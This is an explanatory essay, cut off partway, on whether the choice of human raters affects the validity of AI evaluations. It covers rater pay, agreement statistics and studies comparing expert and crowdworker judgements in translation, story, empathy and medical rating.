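# College-educated, crowdsourced and offshore raters in AI evaluation: does sourcing affect the validity of results?

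## Who rates AI systems, and what makes a rating valid

In human evaluation of an AI system, people read the system's output and judge it. These people are raters, though employers may call them annotators, labellers, judges or trainers. AI companies train their models on raters' judgements, and evaluators use the judgements to rank models or to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Raters may be physicians in the United States, members of the public who signed up on a website, or staff of an outsourcing firm in a lower-wage country. Companies and researchers disagree about how much the choice of raters matters.

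A certificate is an evaluator's public statement that a system met some standard. For example, EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* for the first quarter of 2026 gives the Chinese model GLM-5 a C, with 63 points out of 100. If a certificate for a government chatbot reported that "human raters found 96% of its answers safe", an official deciding whether to release the chatbot to the public would want to know who those raters were. It's less obvious what the official should do with an answer like "college graduates" or "a team in Manila". That answer might be relevant to whether the 96% figure is valid, or it might only describe the raters.

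### What raters do and what they earn

A rater may score an output, pick the better of two or more outputs, or mark the errors in a text. OpenAI used versions of all three methods to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or made up facts. They then ranked the outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. Raters saw four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

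Raters work from a rubric, the written instructions and criteria for the job. At Mercor, a Bay Area company that recruits professionals for AI developers, contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief (Fortune, 2026). Some contractors are also paid to write rubrics. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows "Katya", a former journalist who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of what made an answer ideal.

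Evaluators find raters through several channels. Crowdworkers pick up individual tasks on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Contracted raters work for or through an outsourcing firm, at home or abroad. Some developers recruit raters directly. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own raters and built its own website instead of using Mechanical Turk. "Offshore" only means that a rater lives outside the country the evaluation is for, usually in one with lower wages, so an offshore rater can be a crowdworker or a contracted rater. A domain expert has professional training or practice in the subject of the output. A credential is a formal qualification, such as a degree or a licence, that an evaluator uses to select raters.

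Advertised hourly pay in 2026 varies widely. Recruiters offer a civil rights attorney up to $400 and a software engineer up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average range for expert-level work at $75 to $200, while its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* gives $31 as the national average for freelance AI trainers in early 2026. Mercor sells expert labour, so it has some interest in showing a gap between expert and average pay. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives $12 to $25 for simple tasks.

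Pay also varies by country. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), drawing on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for US physicians who evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. La diaria's *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (2026) describes an even lower rate. A student in Yaoundé, whom it calls Boris, earned less than one euro for four hours of work on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform. He was outlining cars and pedestrians in street scenes to prepare training data, which is different from rating, though the same industry pays for both.

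These pay gaps are not a reliable measure of rater quality, because the jobs differ as well as the people. A cardiologist on Outlier, for example, designs difficult cases, checks AI-written reports and ranks answers. Pay also varies widely within one kind of work in one country. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public job boards, covers roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners a median of $24. For the typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform advertised about 4.35 times the rate of the lowest-paying one. These figures are advertised rates, which may differ from what workers receive, and Dagens PS relays accounts from workers who got as little as 3 euros an hour.

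Raters' pay depends partly on where they live. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) examined a large platform where workers worldwide compete for the same remote jobs, and found that location accounted for over a third of the variation in pay. The data are some years old and cover remote work in general, but there is no obvious reason rating would be different. If an evaluator reports only that its raters were highly paid, readers learn little about what those raters knew.

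### What "college-educated versus offshore" runs together

Choosing between college-educated, crowdsourced and offshore raters involves at least five attributes: general education, knowledge of the subject, language and place, the recruitment channel, and the training and supervision raters get on the job. Any of these could affect a rating, and one doesn't reliably predict the others.

The InstructGPT raters, though now a historical case, show how badly the labels "college-educated," "crowdsourced" and "offshore" can fail to separate raters into distinct groups. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Of the respondents, 52.6% had an undergraduate degree, 36.8% had a master's, and 10.5%, or two people, had stopped at high school.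 The published table doesn't break down education by nationality, but about eight respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi and only two of the 19 lacked a degree, so at least six of those eight had one.

The raters' nationalities don't show where they lived, and OpenAI said only that they were mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. Fewer than half of the raters answered the survey, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, several raters were very probably both college-educated and offshore. Similarly, 30% of the 21 raters who answered the 2020 summarisation project's survey were Filipino.

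Vendors now advertise college-educated and offshore raters together. Scale AI advertises alumni of every Ivy League school and, on the same page, coverage of more than 120 countries. In *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, Outlier claims a network of over 700,000 "MAs, PhDs, and college graduates worldwide". These are sales claims, but independent reporting makes the overlap plausible. A Pulitzer Center article describes how large numbers of well-educated Venezuelans joined crowd platforms to survive their country's economic crisis. One Venezuelan in Posada's essay, Rogelio, had taught computing. His 13-year-old son discovered that they could earn money by labelling street images, and did some of the work himself. The term "offshore" covers both of them, despite the difference in their education.

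A rater's general education is also a poor guide to their knowledge of a subject. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists Mercor rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and up to $150 for a poet. Both might hold doctorates, but only the dermatologist should judge a chatbot's assessment of a suspicious mole.

Raters' language and location matter to the extent that they differ from those of the people who will use the system. On her second project, Katya scored real conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Katya had a graduate education and had written for a living, so she could presumably judge the English, but neither qualified her to judge whether a learner in Vietnam would find a given correction friendly or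 humiliating. OpenAI tried to handle this sort of problem through its rubric, which reminded raters that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily the president of the United States.

How raters are recruited is now a much weaker indicator of their expertise than it once was. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, so crowdsourced raters are not necessarily laypeople.

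Validity may also depend on training and supervision, which the phrase "college-educated versus offshore" doesn't cover. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT raters by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive content and checking how often they agreed with its researchers. During the project, the researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, by contrast, "Victoria", a communications specialist who rated outputs for a leading AI lab through a broker, described the onboarding as steep and isolating. Soon afterwards, the client cut the time allowed for each task, and raters who ran over the limit lost their pay for that task. This is a single account, but a careful professional with half the time she needs may well produce worse ratings than a less qualified person with enough time.

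Comparisons between groups of raters are hard to interpret when the groups work under different conditions. Suppose American PhDs and Filipino contract raters score the same chatbot differently. If the PhDs also had a longer rubric, more time per answer and someone to answer their questions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the degree or the country.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same output agree. Validity is how well the ratings measure what the evaluator claims they measure, and so support the conclusion the evaluator draws from them. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, but they need some reliability to be valid, since scores that change with every rater can't measure much.

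Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. A reviewer who checks the eligibility rules passes the answer, but another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. If five reviewers use a rubric that covers only factual accuracy, all five will pass the answer, and their perfect agreement won't show that the answer is adequate. The "96% safe" figure in the imaginary certificate could rest on the same kind of agreement.

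OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with harm. Early in the InstructGPT project, it asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but consistency doesn't show that the answers are a valid measure of real harm.

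The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two raters agree, and it can flatter them badly. Say that two raters each judge 100 chatbot answers, and each accepts 90 as safe and rejects 10. They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds respectable. These totals allow only one possible breakdown:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
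| Rater A rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two people who accept 90% of answers at random will also agree most of the time. Both will accept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both will reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone yields agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

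κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For these two raters κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ is so low because, as the table shows, each rater marked ten answers unsafe but they agreed on only two of them. This disagreement matters because the purpose of a safety certificate is to identify unsafe answers.

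Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If both raters had accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68. So a low kappa on a very safe system doesn't by itself prove that the raters were careless, and readers need the counts as well. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, to items that some of them skipped, and to scales on which 6 against 7 should count as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 7.

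*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how 284 research papers used human evaluation, reports a test of its own coders on five papers. They agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice questions with a single answer. After correcting for chance agreement, the difference nearly disappeared, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.52, because two people guessing between two options will agree more often than two people guessing among several.

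In InstructGPT, raters who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are more modest once corrected for chance. If raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree about half the time, the kappas are about 0.45 and 0.55. That baseline is rough, because raters could also declare ties. The unscreened raters were more alike in their judgements, but that doesn't show they were better raters. OpenAI had screened for sensitivity to harmful content, which agreement doesn't measure.

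### Random error and shared error

Raters go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One rater is tired, another misreads a sentence, a third is in a generous mood. Errors of this sort point in no particular direction and tend to cancel when an evaluator averages enough raters. Other errors are common to the whole group, because everybody followed the same faulty rubric or nobody knew that the dose in the chatbot's answer was dangerous. Averaging leaves these exactly where they were. A simple model separates the two:

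rating = true value + shared error + random error

If raters share an error b, and each also makes an independent random error of typical size s, the average of n ratings will typically be off by √(b² + s²/n). Suppose raters on a 7-point scale all tend to rate half a point too high (b = 0.5), and each rating also varies randomly by about one point (s = 1). A single rater will typically be off by 1.12 points, the average of 25 raters by 0.54, and the average of 100 by 0.51. Adding more raters from the same pool can't reduce the error below 0.5. Majority votes on yes-or-no questions have a similar limit.

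The InstructGPT project had some of each problem. To save money, it usually had only one person label each comparison, so random errors in individual labels were not averaged out. OpenAI's researchers also wrote the instructions and ruled on the edge cases, so they passed their own views on to every rater. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

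Agreement statistics can't detect errors that raters share. If anything, shared errors raise agreement, because raters who make the same mistake agree. To find these errors, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the group, such as items with known answers, a record of what happened to people who followed the advice, or a second group of raters who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Shared error is probably the main way sourcing could affect validity. Raters from one profession, one country or one firm's training course may share a bias, and an evaluator who recruits more of them will get a more stable score with the same bias. A mixed group helps only to the extent that its members are biased in different directions.

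How much rater bias matters also depends on what the ratings are used for. If raters score every system half a point too high, the ranking of those systems is unaffected, but a certificate that requires an average of 5 will go to systems that deserve 4.5. If raters favour confident prose and one model writes more confidently than the others, the ranking is distorted too.

The model requires a true value against which to measure error. A drug dose has a correct value, and someone with the right training can check it. Whether a joke is offensive, or a reply to a grieving user is kind, depends at least partly on how people take it, so an evaluator has to decide whose reaction counts before anyone can identify errors. Disputes about sourcing are often about that decision, and they have produced three main views. The first is that evaluators should use credentialed experts, because people without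 training in a subject will miss the same serious errors however many of them there are. The second is that evaluators should use a crowd, because screening raters, giving them clear instructions and pooling several judgements can produce ratings that match those of experts on most tasks at far lower cost. The third is that raters should come from among the people the system affects, because they know best what an answer would do to them.

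## The case for credentialed and expert raters

Raters can only mark down errors they notice. Suppose a chatbot translates a hospital leaflet into fluent English but tells patients to take a tablet before meals, when the original said after. A rater who can't read the original won't catch the mistake, and adding more raters who can't read it won't help. The case for experts rests on errors that raters all miss because they lack the same knowledge.

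Majority voting can even make things worse. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, and the evaluator fails an answer when most raters fail it. A single rater catches the error 30% of the time, a majority of five catches it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 2%. If each rater has a 70% chance, the figures are 70%, 84% and 98%. Adding raters to a majority vote helps only if the typical rater is more likely than not to notice the error, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. An evaluator could instead fail an answer whenever any rater objects, but then a single rater's false alarm would be enough to fail a good answer.

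So the view depends on the empirical claim that most experts catch important errors that most laypeople miss. Translation is the best place to test this claim, because raters can compare the output with an original and translators are a recognisable profession.

### Translation

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) revisited the 2020 news-translation contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They took 1,418 segments of English news for translation into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news for translation into English. They had ten versions for each language pair. Human translators produced three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

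Six professional translators per language pair read the segments in the context of the whole document, without knowing where each translation came from. Using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error added 5 points to the segment's score, a minor one 1 point and a trivial punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. Lower scores were better, and a segment with one mistranslated verb (major) and one clumsy phrase (minor) would score 6. Three translators scored each segment, and its final score was the average of the three.

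If Freitag and colleagues had stopped there, they would have changed the raters and the method together. But they also asked a crowd and a second, separate group of professionals to score the same translations on an ordinary scale from 0 to 6. That gives a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of rater:

| Translation | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals' MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|
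| *Into German* | | | |
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human P (reworded) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (best machine) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A (worst machine) | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| *Into English* | | | |
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| THUNLP (crowd's favourite) | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B (worst machine) | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd and the professionals gave nearly the same score to the best human translation into German. The crowd scored the best machine translation 0.20 points lower than the human one, while the professionals scored it 1.21 points lower. This suggests that the professionals objected to something in the machine's German that the crowd mostly accepted, rather than simply scoring everything more harshly.

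Of the ten English translations, the crowd ranked a machine translation first, while the professionals ranked it seventh. The crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh, and the professionals ranked it second.

The error marks suggest a reason. Mistranslations accounted for most of the major errors in both languages. In English, the machine translations had about 1.5 times as many error points as the human ones for accuracy, but only 1.1 times as many for fluency. They read almost as well as the human translations, and raters would notice much of the difference only by checking the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues also suspect that crowd raters like literal translations because they are easy to check. Human P was an existing German translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. The crowd ranked it below two machine translations, while both groups of professionals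 ranked it above all the machine translations.

This is good evidence for experts, but it applies less broadly than it first appears. The ten versions form 45 pairs, and by the published ranks, the crowd and the professionals using the 0–6 scale ordered 42 of the German pairs the same way. In English, they agreed on 27 of the 44 pairs that the professionals hadn't tied, compared with 22 expected by chance. A company that only wanted to know which German system was best could have used the crowd and done nearly as well. But in both languages, the crowd's ratings would have badly misled anyone using them to certify that machine translation had reached human quality.

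The two pools differed in more than knowledge. The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, although this shouldn't matter much for averages over more than a thousand segments. The difference in practice is a bigger concern, because each professional scored about 7,000 German segments, while the 276 crowd raters averaged about 50 each. Some of the professionals' sharper discrimination could have come from this extra practice.

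Freitag and colleagues say their most striking finding is that MQM overturned WMT's original ranking, but this is weaker evidence about crowds. The two rankings correlated poorly for German and negatively for English. But WMT's German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they put Human P last of the ten. WMT did use a crowd for English, but asked its members to compare each output with a human English translation instead of the Chinese source. Differences in method could explain much of both results.

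Experts may also matter more as systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies in favour of crowdsourced evaluation used older and weaker translation systems. Almost anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but once developers have fixed those, the remaining errors are more likely to require knowledge to spot.

They may also be harder for knowledgeable people to agree on. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, examined how consistently people mark errors in recent translations. It covers two pools of raters who used MQM. One pool marked WMT's 2023 translations in two language pairs, and the other, made up of professionals working for an outside vendor, marked translated web pages in 70 language pairs. The study also covers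 Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler scheme that WMT's raters used on 14 language pairs in 2025. In ESA, raters highlight errors as major or minor and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

The pools read different texts and neither was crowdsourced, so the comparison can't show whether experts rate better than laypeople, or which scheme is better. It does show that even careful human raters often disagree. Under both schemes, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, fell below 0.667 in nearly every language pair. That value is a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Raters also often highlighted different words. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the WMT pool reached 0.51 with MQM and the vendor's pool 0.36.

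Careful selection and the label "professional" evidently weren't enough to ensure consistent marking. The vendor required fluency in the source language and native-level command of the target language, and for rare language pairs it hired linguists when it couldn't find professional graders. But its two rounds of marking for translations from English into Hindi and Thai agreed about as well as chance or worse, and Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty.

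One result from the same study fits the expert argument well, though it has little to do with credentials. In the ESA data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Human raters caught this and gave them zero, as the instructions required, and their alpha was above 0.90. Four AI judges with the same instruction gave the translations high marks because they were otherwise accurate. Seeing the error takes knowledge of Egyptian Arabic, which native speakers have with or without a degree.

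### Stories and emotional support

The argument is harder to test on outputs that have no original to check against. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum and paired each with one fragment by a human writer and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that tended to wander off the prompt. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each fragment from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers all came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform. Three English teachers rated the same fragments through the same interface.

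The teachers rated the human stories 3.82 for relevance and GPT-2's stories 2.54. The workers rated GPT-2's stories 3.44. Three batches of workers, on different days, rated the human stories 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46, so an evaluator who used only the third batch would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people did.

Laypeople could see what was wrong with GPT-2's stories once they had something to compare them with. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new workers the human and GPT-2 stories side by side, the relevance scores were 3.49 for the human stories and 2.70 for GPT-2's, and a gap also appeared in the coherence scores.

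The teachers had not needed a side-by-side comparison, possibly because they had each rated 200 human stories a week earlier. They said afterwards that it took 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers rated only one or two. Many workers also hurried, and about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a task. Practice and attention may therefore explain a good part of the teachers' advantage, and an evaluator can find or train practiced, attentive raters without requiring teaching certificates.

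The teachers were cheap. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with teachers from the researchers' own networks and $144 on Mechanical Turk. Three certified teachers hired on Upwork reproduced the pattern for $262.50. At these prices, Karpinska and colleagues' advice to use experts whenever possible is hard to dispute, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to much more expensive experts, such as lawyers at $300 an hour.

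Other research suggests reserving experts for certain qualities of a text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk raters judge a text more by its form than by its content. It also cites work in which crowdworkers were suitable for rating most qualities, as long as the researchers interpreted the results carefully, but had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repeated itself.

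Expertise in emotional support is more surprising, since everybody has some experience of giving and receiving it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 200 written conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. They drew 50 from each of four collections, which each had their own questions. Together, the questions covered 21 components of empathy, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. Three communication specialists answered every question that applied to each conversation. The builders of three of the collections supplied the crowd's answers for those, and the researchers recruited 150 raters on Prolific for the fourth.

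They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements on a scale more than near misses. The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58. The crowd's kappa with the experts' middle rating ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. (The paper is slightly inconsistent. Its discussion gives the median as 0.20, and its table includes a value of 0.70, above the 0.63 maximum, but the median of the table's 21 values is 0.33.) On four components, including fluency and relevance, the crowd agreed with the experts' middle rating more closely than the experts typically agreed with each other.

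The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Three of the 21 measure faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions, so the higher score was more favourable on at least 15 components. In the collection where several crowd raters read each conversation, averaging their scores didn't bring the crowd up to the level of agreement among experts.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One crowd rater agreed, but others took it as validating, as an invitation to say more, or as a sign of understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd,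 because a stray reading is more likely with more raters, and a conversation could have as many as 11 crowd raters but only ever had three experts.

The bigger difficulty is that all three experts co-wrote the paper and one trained under another, so some of their agreement may come from having learned the same approach. For one collection, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of its nine components, the crowd came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the recipients' scores, which would make the match artificial. That's possible, but if empathy is partly a matter of how the recipient feels, the crowd's higher scores can't simply be counted as mistakes.

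### When experts disagree

The main objection to relying on experts is that they often disagree. If two physicians would give opposite verdicts on a chatbot's answer, an evaluator who hires only one of them gets a result that depends on the choice of physician.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a test of medical AI in which physicians judge whether answers meet written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas say the original HealthBench paper reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. This is a little lower than the disagreement rate implies, probably because the two papers measured agreement differently. Because the physicians passed 77% of answers, they would often agree by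 chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of slightly under 0.4.

Professionals in other fields don't do much better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of AI systems on work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, film editing and nursing. People in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and took over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, about the same as the screened InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI hadn't hired for any profession. The tasks were too different to compare the two groups directly, but paying for experts clearly doesn't guarantee agreement.

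Freitag's professional translators also disagreed with one another. The harshest of the six who marked the English translations recorded 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. The two separate groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5.

Defenders of expert rating can reasonably reply that a disagreement between experts is easier to resolve than a problem no rater noticed. Two physicians who argue about whether an answer needed a warning have both noticed that it is missing, and the evaluator can settle the argument by asking a third physician or tightening the rubric. A layperson who passes the answer because it reads well hasn't considered the warning. If a whole group of raters misses it, the evaluator has no similar way to find out.

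The HealthBench data lend this some support. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. This result is partly built into the method, because they judged an answer's quality from the same votes whose disagreement they were explaining. The pattern also appeared in a stricter analysis, but it explained only about 3% of the variation.

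In HealthBench, a physician's general leniency accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the written criterion accounted for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest was specific to the case. The physicians therefore differed little in overall strictness, so OpenAI couldn't have picked between strict and lenient graders. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation.

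The reply fits the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study less well. Two of them met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. They began by rating the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier score, apparently through a simple lapse. Other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story depended on. So some disagreement between experts comes from the same failure to notice things that the reply attributes to laypeople. After talking, the two reached consensus on 80% of the stories. That's encouraging for expert panels, but it required a conversation, and most evaluations only collect separate scores and average them.

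Evaluators still need many ratings when they use experts. Freitag and colleagues estimated that an evaluator would need about 950 professional ratings per system to come close to their full ranking for German, and about 3,700 for English. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how much random error to accept in return for less of the error that raters have in common. None of the studies here separates the effect of a degree from that of years of practice, so they don't show which part of an expert's background matters.

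Most of this research is also limited because it treats experts as the standard. Freitag and colleagues call their professionals' MQM ratings a "platinum standard" and judge the other ratings by how well they match. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to health questions, likewise checks its automated grader against HealthBench's physicians. Disagreement with experts shows that a rater is wrong only if the experts were right. The physicians' grades record their opinions of an answer and don't measure what happened to a patient who followed it.

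The translation and story studies are stronger evidence because the researchers knew which texts were written by people and the raters didn't. The professionals placed all five human translations above every machine translation, and the teachers scored the human stories well above GPT-2's. These results are a partial, independent check on the experts if the human work really was better, which was a fairly safe assumption for the systems of 2019 and 2020. By 2025, the professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Evaluators can therefore no longer identify good raters by checking whether they prefer the human work.

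## The case for a screened, trained and pooled crowd

Supporters of crowdsourcing argue that good ratings come mainly from a good process, in which the evaluator tests applicants on the task itself, explains it properly, checks the work and combines several judgements of each answer. This argument doesn't require a random stranger to read as well as a professional translator. On this view, a degree is a rough substitute for information that the evaluator can get directly. If the job is to spot unsupported claims in summaries, the evaluator can test applicants on a few summaries, and those who pass have shown the skill, whatever their education.

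The research that favours experts is compatible with this argument, because practice and care may explain much of the advantage that Karpinska's teachers and Freitag's translators had over the crowd. If so, a good process might get the same results from almost any literate pool.

### How many crowdworkers equal one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and bought ten new labels per item on Mechanical Turk. In the most detailed comparison, workers and six experts scored the same 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive they were. Snow and colleagues measured how well a person's scores correlated with the experts' average, where 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they are unrelated.

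A single worker did worse than a single expert on all seven scales. Averaging the workers' scores changed this:

| Scale | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Negative or positive | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
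| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

Overall, four workers were enough to match one expert. This doesn't show that crowds and experts are equally good, since an average of four experts would presumably beat one expert too. But matching an expert this way was very cheap, as all 7,000 labels cost $2. Fear was the exception, perhaps because ten workers were too few, or because the workers shared an idea of what is frightening that differed from the experts'.

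In another task, workers decided which sense of "president" a sentence used. Their majority vote differed from the reference label on only one of 177 examples, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The reference label wrongly identified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected it.

These results may not extend to harder work, such as judging whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn, such as deciding whether a headline is sad.

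### Why pooling works, and when it fails

As the case for experts noted, a majority of five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. That figure adds up the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right, with ten ways to pick the three and five ways to pick the four:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If the five raters all make the same mistakes, their votes amount to one vote repeated five times, and the majority stays at 70%.

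Real crowds probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on the 60% of answers that are easy, but only 40% of the time on the other 40%, which contain a plausible error. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99% of the easy answers but only 32% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. With 25 raters, overall accuracy drops to 66%, because a bigger crowd is wrong more often about the hard answers. An evaluator who knows only that the raters are 70% accurate on average can't tell whether pooling them will help a lot, a little or not at all.

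Evaluators can also give better raters more weight. Snow and colleagues used items with expert labels to estimate how often each worker made each kind of error. In a simpler version of their method, a worker with accuracy *a* gets a vote of this size:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% worker outvotes two 70% workers but loses to three. Someone who guesses gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

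That's a useful gain from a fairly small amount of expert labour. But the method assumes that workers' errors are independent given the correct answer, so it won't correct an error that nearly everyone makes.

Pooling might also dilute individual bias. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to score headlines and found that, on five of the seven scales, it performed better when trained on one set of crowd labels than on one expert's labels. They suggest this was because several workers contributed to each crowd set, so no one person's habits dominated it.

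### Screening, checking and training

An evaluator can try to get better raw judgements by improving the raters or the procedure, and supporters of crowds usually want to do both. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert's *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* makes this distinction in its title.

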